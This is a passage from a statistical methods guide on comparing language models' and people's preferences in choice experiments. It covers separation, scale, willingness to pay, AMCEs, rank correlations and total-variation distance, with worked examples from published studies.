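Researchers can also use interactions to test whether people and models differ, by fitting both sets of choices together and multiplying each attribute by an indicator for the model's choices. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this in a study of 530 people from 52 countries, who talked to four chatbots side by side and ranked them. GPT-4o then simulated each participant in a parallel experiment. Each extra 100 characters of text raised the odds that a chatbot was ranked first by about 15%, and the effect was similar for people and simulated users.

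Position affected people's and GPT-4o's rankings differently. People ranked the chatbot in the first position best in 24.1% of trials and the one in the last position best in 28.6%. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%. A joint fit of this kind assumes that both sets of choices are equally random. If they are not, all the effects can differ by a common factor even when people and the model have the same priorities.

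### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

In the conditional logit, the ratio of the probabilities of choosing options i and j is exp(Vᵢ − Vⱼ), which depends only on those two options. Adding or removing a third option therefore does not change the ratio. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The conditional logit model fails when options are close substitutes. Suppose a second flat becomes available in the same building as the flat with the short commute, and the two are identical in every way that matters to people. People who prefer the cheap flat have no reason to switch, so its share should stay at 57%, with about 21% for each of the other two. But the model keeps the ratio between the cheap flat and each of its rivals at 3.32 to 2.46, so it predicts 40% for the cheap flat and 30% for each of the others.

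The error comes from the assumption of independent noise. If somebody likes the building for a reason that the data do not record, that reason raises the noise terms for both flats in it. Koyejo's *Human Preference Models* gives one remedy, drawing the noise terms from a joint normal distribution that allows correlations between them. The property can also fail without close substitutes. Adding a third flat that is slightly worse than the quiet flat in every way may make the quiet flat look better by comparison and raise its share.

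A test that uses only pairs can neither confirm nor refute the property, because it never adds a third flat. This is a problem when a researcher uses effects from pairs to predict choices from a longer list, so it is worth running a few tasks with three options first.

### When a respondent always chooses alike

A language model can make the same choice every time, which prevents a finite estimate. This problem is much rarer in pooled data from many people. Suppose a model is given the rent-only task 40 times and always chooses the cheap flat. The log-likelihood of these choices is −5.08 if the effect of rent is 2, −0.27 if it is 5 and −0.002 if it is 10. It keeps rising towards zero but never reaches it, so no finite effect is the best one. The matching condition cannot be met either, because any finite effect gives an expected total below the 40 cheap flats chosen. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy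 and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) states as a formal proposition that finite coefficients cannot produce probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

Statisticians call this *separation*. It is complete if some weighted sum of the attributes predicts every choice, and quasi-complete if the weighted sum is never wrong but leaves some choices tied. Data without separation have *overlap*. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (2026) gives an example of quasi-complete separation from a survey of visits to a lake in Texas, where everyone who had paid the annual user fee visited at least once that year.

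Quasi-complete separation affects more than one estimate. If a model always takes the cheaper flat when the rents differ but varies its answers otherwise, the estimated effect of rent is infinite. The other four estimates are finite, but they depend entirely on the 10 of the 31 tasks in which the rents are equal. Under complete separation, none of the estimates is finite. The choices may still show how the model ranks the attributes, because a model that always accepts a worse commute for a lower rent clearly ranks rent higher, but they do not show by how much.

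Software seldom reports separation plainly. The fitting algorithm keeps raising the likelihood until the gains become too small to register, then stops, often with a warning about convergence or about fitted probabilities of 0 or 1. The coefficient it returns is just the value it had reached when it stopped. The standard error is typically very large, so the p-value is close to 1. A reader may conclude from this that the attribute has no effect, when it may have determined every choice.

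### Separation in the pain-and-pleasure tables

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) had nine language models play a game in which the model picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In one version, the researchers told the model that picking 3 would also bring a momentary pain, and described its intensity either as a number from 1 to 10 or in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". Each model played 50 times at each intensity, at temperature 1. The researchers then used a logistic regression to test whether the stated intensity changed the probability of picking 3.

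The following table sets some of the regression results beside the choices behind them. The odds ratio is the exponential of the coefficient.

| Model | Pain scale | Picked 3 | Coefficient | p-value | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | numbers | 0 of 500 | 1.27 | 0.999 | 0 to infinity |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | numbers | 0 of 500 | 1.27 | 0.999 | 0 to infinity |
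| PaLM 2 | numbers | 0 of 500 | 1.27 | 0.999 | 0 to infinity |
| GPT-4o mini | words | 0 of 400 | −1.56 | 1.000 | 0 to infinity |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | words | 0 of 400 | 0.96 | 0.972 | 0 to infinity |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | words | 159 of 400 | none | none | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | numbers | 118 of 500 | −2.79 | below 0.001 | 0.03 to 0.13 |

The top three rows are identical because the three models never picked 3, so the software fitted the same data three times. Taken literally, the coefficient of 1.27 means that more pain made these models more likely to pick 3. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro also had identical records on the scale in words, yet their coefficients have opposite signs. An interval from zero to infinity covers every possible odds ratio, so the regression gives no information about the effect. Keeling and colleagues concluded that these models avoided pain whatever its intensity,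 and the counts support that for the intensities they tested.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's response to the pain scale in words was one of the sharpest in the study, but it has no estimate. The model always picked 3 when the pain was mild or less, picked it in 9 of 50 games when the pain was moderate, and never picked it when the pain was worse. The researchers describe this as perfect separation at every level, but the mixed answers at "moderate" make the separation quasi-complete.

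On the numerical scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved almost the same way. It always picked 3 at levels 1 and 2 and gave mixed answers at level 3. After that it picked 3 in only three games, two at level 5 and one at level 6. Without those three answers out of 500, the data would have separated here too, and the coefficient, estimated at −2.79, would have had no finite estimate.

### Finding and treating separation

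A researcher can test for separation before fitting the model. For each choice between two flats, the researcher subtracts the rejected flat's attributes from the chosen flat's. The data are separated if some set of weights makes the weighted sum of these differences zero or positive for every choice and positive for at least one. Linear programming can search for such weights efficiently.

*The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2026) uses a linear program in this way on survey data about people's trust in a health-data provider. The search located the problem in one part of the data. Merging two levels of trust did not solve it, but dropping the interaction between trust and knowledge did. An interaction divides the data into small groups, in which everyone is much more likely to give the same answer.

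Dropping a predictor can help when the study is not about that predictor. *BiasTrace* (2026) examined the reasoning behind language models' biased answers, and one of its labels almost perfectly predicted the outcome in part of the data. The researchers compared an unstable fit with all the labels, a fit with a penalty on large coefficients, and an ordinary fit without that label. The coefficient for overthinking was about 2.06 in all three, which is good evidence that the problem had not affected it. But in a study of priorities, the attribute that causes separation is probably the most important one, so dropping it would remove the main result.

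A better option is usually to penalize very large effects. A *ridge* penalty subtracts a multiple of the squared effects from the log-likelihood. A Bayesian normal prior centred on zero does the same when the researcher reports the most probable value. Firth's method uses a penalty that depends on how much information the data provide at each value of the effects. In the rent-only task, this is equivalent to adding half a choice to each flat, so 40 choices against 0 become 40.5 against 0.5.

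These methods give finite estimates, but their values depend partly on the method and the number of samples. The table shows the estimated effect of rent when a model chooses the cheap flat every time.

| Method | 40 samples | 400 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | no finite estimate | no finite estimate |
| Firth's penalty | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 2.5 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
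| Normal prior, standard deviation 1 | 2.6 | 4.5 |

A researcher who samples one model 40 times and another 400 times could conclude that rent affects the second model's choices more, even though both made the same choice every time. The penalty and the number of samples per task should be the same for all models. The report should also give the raw shares and show whether the order of the attributes stays the same under a different penalty.

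The intervals should also be read with caution. *Jeffreys-Type Penalized GEE for Correlated Binary Data with an Odds-Ratio Parameterization* (2026) simulated data in which each subject gave several related answers, as people do when they work through 31 tasks. Under quasi-complete separation, the ordinary method failed in every simulation, while the penalised versions converged at least 99.87% of the time. But with small samples, the penalised versions' intervals contained the true value less often than they should have.

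If a provider reveals answer probabilities, using them avoids the problem for one-token answers. For example, a model that picks the cheap flat in all 40 samples may give it a probability of 99.9%. The log-odds are then 6.9, which is finite, so the fit needs no penalty.

### Reading a table from a shopping-agent study

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to find out what drives AI agents' purchases. In each trial, an agent looked at a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and put one in its cart. The researchers generated 500 scenarios in each of eight product categories, with random positions, badges, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Their conditional logit has an effect for each of these, plus a constant for each product that absorbs its brand, picture and everything else about it that stays the same across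 scenarios.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The default prompt asked for a good product for a typical person. A second version told the agent to ignore position, and a third added that the user is price sensitive. The table gives the main effects for Claude Sonnet 4, with standard errors in brackets.

| Effect | Default, August | Default, September | Ignore position | Ignore position, price-sensitive user |
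|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1.224 (0.046) | 1.250 (0.046) | 1.039 (0.045) | 0.602 (0.052) |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 1.060 (0.077) | 1.009 (0.078) | 0.686 (0.081) | −0.010 (0.110) |
| Logarithm of price | −1.623 (0.079) | −1.740 (0.080) | −1.762 (0.080) | −5.644 (0.141) |
| Rating, per star | 4.913 (0.218) | 4.886 (0.220) | 5.788 (0.229) | 2.072 (0.233) |
| Logarithm of reviews | 0.415 (0.023) | 0.431 (0.023) | 0.583 (0.024) | 0.248 (0.024) |

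The price effect went from about −1.6 in the original run to −5.6 under the third prompt. The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, because their prompts differ in only one sentence, which moved the effect from −1.762 to −5.644. Price enters the model as a logarithm, so the effect describes percentage changes in price. A price cut of 10% multiplies the odds of a purchase by 1.20 under the second prompt and by 1.81 under the third. For a product that sells in 10% of trials, the cut would raise its share to 11.8% under the second prompt and 16.8% under the third.

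The numbers within a column have different units, so a rating effect of 5.8 does not mean that ratings matter three times as much as price. Converted into prices, an extra 0.1 stars offsets a price rise of 39% under the second prompt, but less than 4% with a price-sensitive user. The price effect tripled while the rating effect fell by nearly two-thirds, which indicates that Claude's priorities changed. Greater consistency alone would have increased all the effects by the same factor.

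Claude's top-row effect fell from 1.250 to 1.039 when it was told to ignore position. Allouah and colleagues report that the instruction made no statistically significant difference to Claude's effects, but this drop is over three times its standard error if the two runs are independent, which suggests that it is significant. They are right that the instruction left most of the position effect in place.

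The sentence about price also greatly strengthened the price effect in the other models, from −1.750 to −9.243 for GPT-4.1 and from −2.035 to −6.612 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's results were also less stable over time. Its top-row effect rose from 0.344 in August to 0.659 in September with the same prompt, and an earlier preview version had slightly favoured the bottom row.

Separation probably affected these tables as well. In a text-only version of the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 made 4,000 choices among eight products, which should give 32,000 rows of data. The table for the default prompt lists 24,500, exactly what would remain if 15 of the 64 products were missing. Claude probably never chose those products, in which case their constants would have no finite estimate, and some software drops such rows automatically. Under the price-sensitive prompt, the number of rows falls to 22,500,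 which would mean that four more products were never chosen.

The study had no human participants. Allouah and colleagues note that the price effects under the default prompt, between −1.6 and −2.2, are broadly similar to published estimates for human shoppers, but the human estimates come from other products and settings.

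## Comparing fitted effects with rank correlation

Fitting a conditional logit model to each set of choices gives two columns of effects, one for people and one for the language model. Subtracting one column from the other is misleading because the size of a fitted effect depends on how consistently respondents choose as well as on what they value.

### Scale

*Scale* is a common multiplier on all of a respondent's effects. *Preference heterogeneity in health valuation* writes the conditional logit with the scale, μ, made explicit:

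P(i) = exp(μVᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(μVⱼ)

Only the product of μ and each weight can be estimated from the choices. A respondent with a rent weight of 1.2 and a scale of 1 chooses the same way as one with a rent weight of 0.6 and a scale of 2, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Researchers usually set the scale to 1, as *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* notes, so each fitted effect is the weight multiplied by the respondent's actual scale. Model A's doubled effects could therefore come from a respondent with the same priorities as the people but half as much noise.

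Disagreement within a group also shrinks its fitted effects. Suppose people choose between a cheap flat with a long commute and a more expensive flat with a short one. The log-odds of choosing the cheap flat are 2 for half the people and −1.4 for the other half. The average is 0.3, but 54% of the group choose the cheap flat, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.16. A language model that answered like a single person with log-odds of 0.3 would show an effect about twice as large as the group's.

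In the flat example, the average absolute gap from the people's effects is 0.62 for Model A and 0.12 for Model B. Subtracting effects therefore makes Model B appear about five times closer to people than Model A is, although only Model B's priorities differ from theirs.

Few studies check for this. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a review of 28 choice experiments with people, found that 20 examined differences in preferences but only one analysed differences in scale. A heteroskedastic conditional logit can do so by letting the scale vary between groups. The researcher fits both sets of choices together, with one shared set of effects and an extra multiplier for the language model. For the flats, this joint fit has six parameters, while two separate fits have ten. If the separate fits explain the choices much better, the language model and the people differ in more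 than consistency. A joint fit to Model A's and the people's choices would give a multiplier of about 2 and explain the choices almost as well as separate fits.

### Ratios and willingness to pay

Dividing one effect by another cancels the scale. When the denominator is the effect of money, the ratio is the *willingness to pay*, the price change that would offset a change in the attribute. In the flat example, £400 of rent is worth 1.2 to people and a short commute is worth 0.9, so they would pay 0.9 / 1.2 × £400 = £300 a month for a short commute.

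| Better level | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short commute | £300 | £300 | £533 |
| Quiet street | £200 | £200 | £267 |
| Bright flat | £100 | £100 | £133 |
| Balcony | £33 | £33 | £44 |

Model A's valuations now match people's exactly. Model B's valuations of quiet, light and a balcony are a third higher than people's, although its effects for those attributes are the same as theirs. The difference comes entirely from its weaker rent effect, which is the denominator of each valuation. A surprising set of valuations may therefore reflect an unusual rent effect alone.

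The hotel study *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* shows how misleading raw effects can be. It compares the models' valuations with those from a 2015 study of people choosing rooms in a Hong Kong hotel. The effects in the top two rows below are per standard deviation of the attribute, and the valuations are in Hong Kong dollars.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
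|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of price | −1.17 | −3.12 | −13.25 | |
| Effect of club access | 1.94 | 3.72 | 9.94 | |
| Value of club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Value of free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |
| Value of a guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Value of a harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Value of a fuller minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Value of each extra floor | 8.3 | 10.6 | 10.7 | 22 |

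Gemini would pay less than half as much as Llama for club access. Its effect for access is five times Llama's, but its price effect is eleven times Llama's. Comparing raw effects for access would therefore reverse the order of the three models. Gemini's choices also follow the attributes more closely. The pseudo-R², a measure of how much the attributes improve the fit, is 0.92 for Gemini and 0.63 for Llama.

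Estimates of willingness to pay become unreliable when price has little effect on choices. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, Gemini's implied value for club access rose to 92,562 Hong Kong dollars a night. Adding three past choices of expensive rooms made the price effect positive, so all the valuations became negative and meaningless.

Some of the ordinary valuations are also unstable. Swapping the order of the rooms moved the value of a view from 511 to 193 for Llama and from 116 to 365 for GPT-4o, but only from 264 to 241 for Gemini. With the rooms swapped, Llama valued an extra floor at 27.5 dollars, above the human figure. Any ratio of effects needs a confidence interval, and *Preferences for aspects of antenatal and newborn screening* recommends computing it with either the delta method, which is an approximation formula, or the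 Krinsky-Robb method, which draws many sets of effects from their estimated joint distribution and computes the ratio for each set.

### Life stories and GPT-5.4

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) shows how scale affects a real comparison, because it measured how noisy its respondents were. In each task, respondents read two completed life stories and chose the life they would prefer. The researchers wrote 28 template stories and randomised the income, age at death, year of death, and sentences about hardship at work and good health. Their sample of 2,907 people, weighted to resemble US adults, made 29,748 choices. GPT-5.4, instructed to answer as an adult American, judged the same pairs, either directly with one letter or after reasoning. It judged them before the human results were published, so it could not have learned those results.

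Some people saw the same pair of stories again four weeks later and made the same choice 74% of the time, a correlation of 0.49 between the two answers. For GPT-5.4, the correlation was 0.83 with direct answers and 0.88 with reasoning. The researchers assume that a respondent answers at random a fraction r of the time and otherwise follows a fixed preference. The correlation is then (1 − r)², so r is 30% for people, 9% for GPT-5.4 with direct answers and 6% with reasoning.

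The regression is linear, so random answers shrink every effect by the fraction r. If GPT-5.4 had the same preferences as the people, its direct answers would produce effects about 1.3 times as large as the people's (0.91 / 0.70). The table shows the model's results as multiples of the people's. Dividing each effect by the income effect gives the valuations.

| | Direct answer | After reasoning |
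|---|---|---|
| Effect of income | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Effect of longevity | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Effect of hardship at work | 0.87 | 1.56 |
| Value of longevity | 1.45 | 2.27 |
| Value of avoiding hardship | 0.69 | 1.75 |

The difference in noise alone would produce about the observed income multiple of 1.27. In income terms, the model valued avoiding hardship about 31% less than people did, although its hardship effect was close to theirs, at 0.87 times the size. For direct answers, Abdel Haq and colleagues could not reject equal valuations, but this is weak evidence of equality because the estimates differ by 31% and 45%. With reasoning, the difference in the value of longevity was significant.

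The researchers also estimated the value of each template story apart from its randomised details. People's valuations of the 28 stories explained 84% of the variation in the model's valuations when it answered directly (slope 1.00) and 58% when it reasoned first (slope 1.28). The slope adds information because the correlation could be perfect even if the model valued everything at twice what people do.

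The correlation between the model's choice and a random person's was 0.36 with reasoning and 0.33 without it, compared with 0.22 between two people. By this measure alone, the version with reasoning looked better, even though its valuations were less accurate. The valuations alone would not have shown that the version without reasoning had a position effect about five times as large as people's and in the opposite direction.

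### Average marginal component effects

Political scientists often report the *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE, instead of fitting a logit. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Hung et al., 2026) defines it as the average change in the probability that respondents choose a profile when one attribute moves from a reference level to another. The other attributes stay fixed, and the change is averaged over their distribution. The paper also expresses the AMCE as the difference between two marginal means, where a marginal mean is the share of profiles with a given level that respondents choose.

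If both flats in every pair are drawn at random, the people's effects imply that they choose 62% of the cheap flats they see and 38% of the expensive ones. The AMCE of low rent is therefore 24 percentage points. The AMCE is easy to interpret, but it depends on the study's design. If the two flats never differed in anything except rent, the same people would produce an AMCE of 27 points.

AMCEs also depend on noise. Model A's AMCE for low rent is 34 points, and its AMCE for a balcony is 2.7 points, compared with 2.0 for the people. Doubling the logit effects raised both by around 40%, so AMCEs reduce differences in scale but don't remove them. If instead 20% of answers are coin flips, every AMCE shrinks by 20%.

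Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight prominent studies and found that a large amount of the variation in people's answers was effectively random. According to *Correct Measurement-Error Bias*, a guide to the projoint software for their method, uncorrected estimates understate preferences and can falsely suggest indifference. The correction requires only one repeated task. For example, under the life-story study's assumption about random answers, the researcher would divide people's AMCEs by 0.70. This corrects for noise in each person's answers but not for disagreement between people, so people's AMCEs may still be smaller than a model's.

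### Distances between sets of effects

An older comparison shows the effect of ignoring scale. The Moral Machine asked people whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), bin Ahmad and Takemoto gave similar dilemmas to 52 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. Most of the models judged 10,000 or 50,000 dilemmas each. The researchers estimated average marginal component effects (AMCEs) for nine attributes, such as species, age and number of lives. They then measured each model's Euclidean distance from people, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their AMCEs.

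GPT-4 came closest to people, at a distance of 0.6 to 0.8 depending on the version. Its AMCEs for saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones were above 0.9, against about 0.6 for people. Its effects were also larger than people's for gender (0.4 against 0.1), obeying the law (0.6 against 0.3) and saving pedestrians over passengers (0.5 against 0.1). It reversed the human preference only for physical fitness (−0.1 against 0.2). These six gaps give a distance of about 0.8, and the reversal accounts for only about 15% of the sum of their squares.

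Claude 3 Opus, at a distance of 1.2, instead reversed people's preferences on fitness, social status and pedestrians, and those three gaps make up roughly three-quarters of its squared distance. The distance alone doesn't distinguish amplification from reversal. A rank correlation would have ignored much of GPT-4's amplification, but Claude's reversals would have lowered it.

Greater consistency may explain part of GPT-4's amplification. If we treat each attribute in isolation, a fourfold increase in scale would turn the human AMCEs of 0.1 for gender and 0.6 for species into 0.38 and 0.99, close to GPT-4's values. But it would also turn the human AMCE of 0.3 for obeying the law into 0.85, well above GPT-4's 0.6, so scale cannot explain all of the amplification.

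Very noisy choices can also distort distances. A model that chose at random would have AMCEs of zero, which is a distance of about 1.1 from the human values reported in the paper. The median open-source model had a distance of 1.2. Larger open-source models tended to be closer to people (a Spearman correlation of −0.54 between size and distance), but this may be partly because small models choose less consistently, rather than because they have different moral priorities.

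*XChoice*, by Qi and colleagues, reported both a distance and a measure that ignores scale. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 the personal details of 4,307 people from the American Time Use Survey. For each person, the models divided the 1,440 minutes of a day between work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and other activities. The researchers then estimated weights for how traits such as age, earnings and marital status shifted the shares of time. These weights apply to traits of the person, not attributes of the options, and come from a model of time shares instead of a logit.

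Cosine similarity compares the direction of two sets of weights. It is 1 if one set is a positive multiple of the other and −1 if it is a negative multiple. Claude 3.7 came closest to people, with a cosine of 0.78 for work, while Qwen 2.5's cosines were negative for all three focal activities. Qi and colleagues also averaged the absolute gaps between weights. By this measure, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were about equally close to people, at 0.128 and 0.126, but their cosines differed. GPT-4o's were moderately positive for all three activities, while DeepSeek-V3's was 0.42 for leisure and negative for work and sleep.

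Cosine similarity has its own weakness because a few large weights dominate it. In the flat example, Model B scores 0.97 even though it swaps the two most important attributes.

### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Rank correlations discard the sizes of the effects and keep only their order. If there are n attributes without ties, and d is the difference between an attribute's ranks for the two respondents, Spearman's rho is

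ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Model A ranks the attributes in the same order as the people do, so every d is 0 and rho is 1. Model B swaps rent and commute, so d is 1 for one of them and −1 for the other, and rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Kendall's tau compares attributes two at a time. A pair is concordant if both respondents put the same attribute higher, and discordant otherwise. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

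τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Five attributes make ten pairs. All ten are concordant for Model A, so tau is 1. For Model B, nine are concordant and one is discordant, so tau is 0.8. Tau is easier to interpret than rho, because a tau of 0.8 means that the respondents agree on 90% of the pairs. Rho gives more weight to attributes whose ranks differ a lot. Tau and rho usually lead to the same conclusion, but their values are not interchangeable.

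Spearman's rho is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks, as *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) explains in a comparison of models' and people's ratings of words. Pearson's correlation of the effects themselves is also unaffected by scale, but extreme values influence it more. Suppose rent has an effect of 5 for both people and a model, and the other four effects are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for people but 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for the model. Pearson's correlation is 0.96 and Spearman's is 0. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) recommends reporting both, since a Pearson value higher than Spearman's indicates that the agreement depends largely on the extremes.

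The drawback of using ranks is that all swaps of neighbouring ranks count equally. Swapping light and a balcony, which hardly matter to people, lowers rho as much as swapping rent and commute. Rank correlation also doesn't measure consistency, so Model A's choice shares could still differ from people's despite its perfect score of 1.

### Signs, ties and levels

Rho can depend on how an attribute is coded if the researcher ranks signed rather than absolute effects. Suppose the researcher codes high rent as 1 and low rent as 0. The rent effect becomes −1.2 for people and −0.9 for Model B, so rent comes last in both signed rankings. The other four attributes are in the same order in both, so Model B's rho rises from 0.9 to 1, even though the choices have not changed.

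Absolute effects avoid this problem because the size of an effect does not depend on which level is coded 1, but they hide differences in sign. A model with an effect of −0.3 for light prefers dark flats as strongly as people prefer bright ones, yet its absolute ranking would match theirs perfectly. XChoice reports a real reversal of this kind, in which people with a spouse at home spent less time on work relative to the reference activity (−0.236), while GPT-4o gave them slightly more (0.046). The safest solution is to code every attribute so that the people's effect is positive, rank the absolute effects, and report separately how many signs agree.

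Tied attributes share the average of their ranks, and the researcher then calculates rho as a Pearson correlation of those ranks. The usual version of Kendall's coefficient for ties, tau-b, is

τ_b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

where N is the number of pairs and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers tied in each ranking. If people value quiet and light equally and a model has the same order except that it puts quiet first, tau-b is 9/√(9 × 10) = 0.95.

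Fitted effects are rarely tied exactly, but they are often nearly tied, and the difference between 0.30 and 0.29 seldom means anything. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* handles a similar problem by also calculating its correlations on ratings rounded to whole numbers. Researchers can likewise round effects before ranking them, provided they fix the rounding rule in advance and divide out scale first. Without dividing out scale, the same rounding would create more ties for the noisier respondent.

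Each attribute should enter the ranking as a single number, because an attribute with three levels counts twice if it enters as two separate effects. A common choice is the range, the difference between the estimated effects of an attribute's best and worst levels. Ranges tend to be too large when estimates are noisy, because the highest and lowest estimates are partly high and low by chance. This bias tends to be larger for attributes with more levels.

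The hotel study shows how much an attribute's rank can depend on its unit. It reports that people valued one extra floor at 22 dollars, which puts floor last among the attributes. But the rooms ranged from the 10th floor to the 26th, and over that range the value comes to 352 dollars, which moves floor to third. The table gives Spearman's rho between the published human valuations and each model's.

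| Ranking | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six attributes, one extra floor | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Six attributes, all 16 floors | −0.14 | −0.43 | 0.31 |
| The same, plus the full price range | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.57 |

With the second ranking, two of the three models go from weak agreement with people to disagreement. The third ranking adds a seventh attribute, the 1,600-dollar price range, which people, GPT-4o and Gemini all rank first and Llama ranks third. All three correlations rise. A list that includes several attributes with an obvious order will produce high correlations for almost any sensible model.

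### How little a few attributes can prove

Two random orders of three attributes agree perfectly one time in six, so a perfect correlation from three attributes is weak evidence of shared priorities. With four attributes, the chance is one in 24. With five, one of the 120 possible orders matches the people's order exactly and four differ from it by a single swap of adjacent attributes. A random order therefore has a 5 in 120 chance, or about 4%, of giving a rho of at least 0.9 and a tau of at least 0.8.

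The values are also coarse. With five attributes, rho moves in steps of 0.1 and tau in steps of 0.2. Between two random orders of n items, rho averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.5 for five items, 0.45 for six and 0.19 for 28. In the hotel study, all three correlations over 16 floors are within one standard deviation of zero. The 28 story templates in the life-story study, by contrast, could give a fairly precise rank correlation.

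Beating a random order is a low standard. Nearly everybody would guess that rent matters more than a balcony, so a model could get this right without resembling any particular group of renters. Agreement between two samples of people is a more demanding benchmark.

### Carrying estimation error into the correlation

A rank correlation treats the estimated order as if it were known. The *bootstrap* shows how much the order could change with new data. For the flat design, it works as follows:

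1. Draw 200 people at random from the original 200, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Keep all 31 answers from each and refit the choice model.
2. Draw 31 tasks with replacement, keep the language model's 40 answers to each, and refit its choice model.
3. Rank both sets of effects and calculate rho and tau.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

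Resampling whole people and whole tasks keeps related answers together, as clustered standard errors do. Abdel Haq and colleagues also resampled whole respondents, 100,000 times, to get standard errors for their noise estimates. A resample can have separation even when the original data do not, so every fit should use the same penalty.

Suppose the people's effects for light and a balcony differ by 0.2, and the standard error of that difference is also 0.2. Their order will reverse in about 16% of resamples. A rho of 0.9 between people and a model could therefore reflect an uncertain order at the bottom of the list rather than a real disagreement. When the true orders agree, such errors usually lower the correlation because they can't raise it above 1. A low value from noisy estimates is therefore not good evidence that people and the model have different priorities.

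The same problem affects distances. In XChoice, the weights for Pacific Islanders and Native Americans made up 42% of the total gap between models and people. Qi and colleagues considered those groups too small for stable inference, so a large part of the reported misalignment may be estimation error.

### Comparing many models at once

With several models, the researcher can calculate a correlation for every pair of respondents and arrange the results in a matrix. For the flats, Spearman's rho gives:

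| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

The row for people gives each model's behavioural alignment, and the other entries show which models resemble one another. If ten models correlate at 0.9 with each other and at 0.3 with people, they share an order that differs from people's. Averaging their answers would make the result look more certain without bringing it closer to people's answers.

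A large matrix will contain some high values by chance. If seventeen models and one group of people each ranked five attributes at random, about six of the 153 pairs would reach a rho of 0.9. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto instead summarised their 52 models with principal component analysis, which places respondents with similar effects near each other on a map. Two dimensions captured 74% of the variation in the nine AMCEs, so some models that look close on the map may differ in the other 26%.

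A correlation matrix can also be calculated directly from choice shares, without fitted effects. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of risky choices, repeated each task ten times per model and calculated Pearson correlations between the models' choice shares across tasks. This avoids assumptions about how attributes combine, but it cannot identify which attribute causes a disagreement. The study also calculates each respondent's *decisiveness*, the average share that goes to the more popular option in a task. In the task that sets rent against commute, the share is 57% for people and 65% for Model A. Correlations omit information about consistency, and reporting decisiveness alongside them recovers some of it, although a group's decisiveness also depends on how much its members agree.

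## Comparing choice distributions with total-variation distance

Rank correlation ignores how consistently respondents choose, but that consistency matters to a survey researcher who wants to know how many people would take each flat. The researcher can check these shares by comparing the language model's and people's choice distributions in each task, without fitting a choice model.

### The definition

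Let pᵢ be the share of people who choose option i in a task, and qᵢ the share of the model's samples that do. The total-variation distance is

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Suppose people's choices split 50%, 30% and 20% across three flats, and a model's split 40%, 25% and 35%. The absolute differences are 10, 5 and 15 points, and half their sum is 15 points, so the total-variation distance is 0.15. This is also the fraction of the model's choices that would have to change for the two distributions to match.

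The distance equals the largest gap in probability over any set of options:

1. For a set S, the gap p(S) − q(S) is the sum of pᵢ − qᵢ over the options in S, which is largest when S contains exactly the options with pᵢ > qᵢ.
2. Both distributions sum to 1, so the positive differences add up to the same amount as the negative ones, and each total is therefore half of Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|.

In the example, 80% of people and 65% of the model's samples choose one of the first two flats. No other set of flats has a larger gap.

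With two options, the differences between the two distributions' shares have the same size and opposite signs, so the total-variation distance is the absolute difference in the share of either option. Several studies below use this quantity under other names.

### Averaging over tasks

With many tasks, the researcher should calculate the distance for each task and then average the distances, because pooling the choices first can hide opposite errors. For example, when two flats differ only in rent, 77% of people choose the better flat, and Model B chooses it in 71% of its samples. When the flats differ only in commute, the figures are 71% for people and 77% for Model B. Over the two tasks together, people and Model B both choose the better flat 74% of the time, so the pooled distance is zero, while the average of the two separate distances is 0.058.

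Pooling cancels errors in opposite directions and averages those in the same direction, so the pooled distance can't exceed the average of the separate distances. A small pooled distance is therefore weak evidence of agreement.
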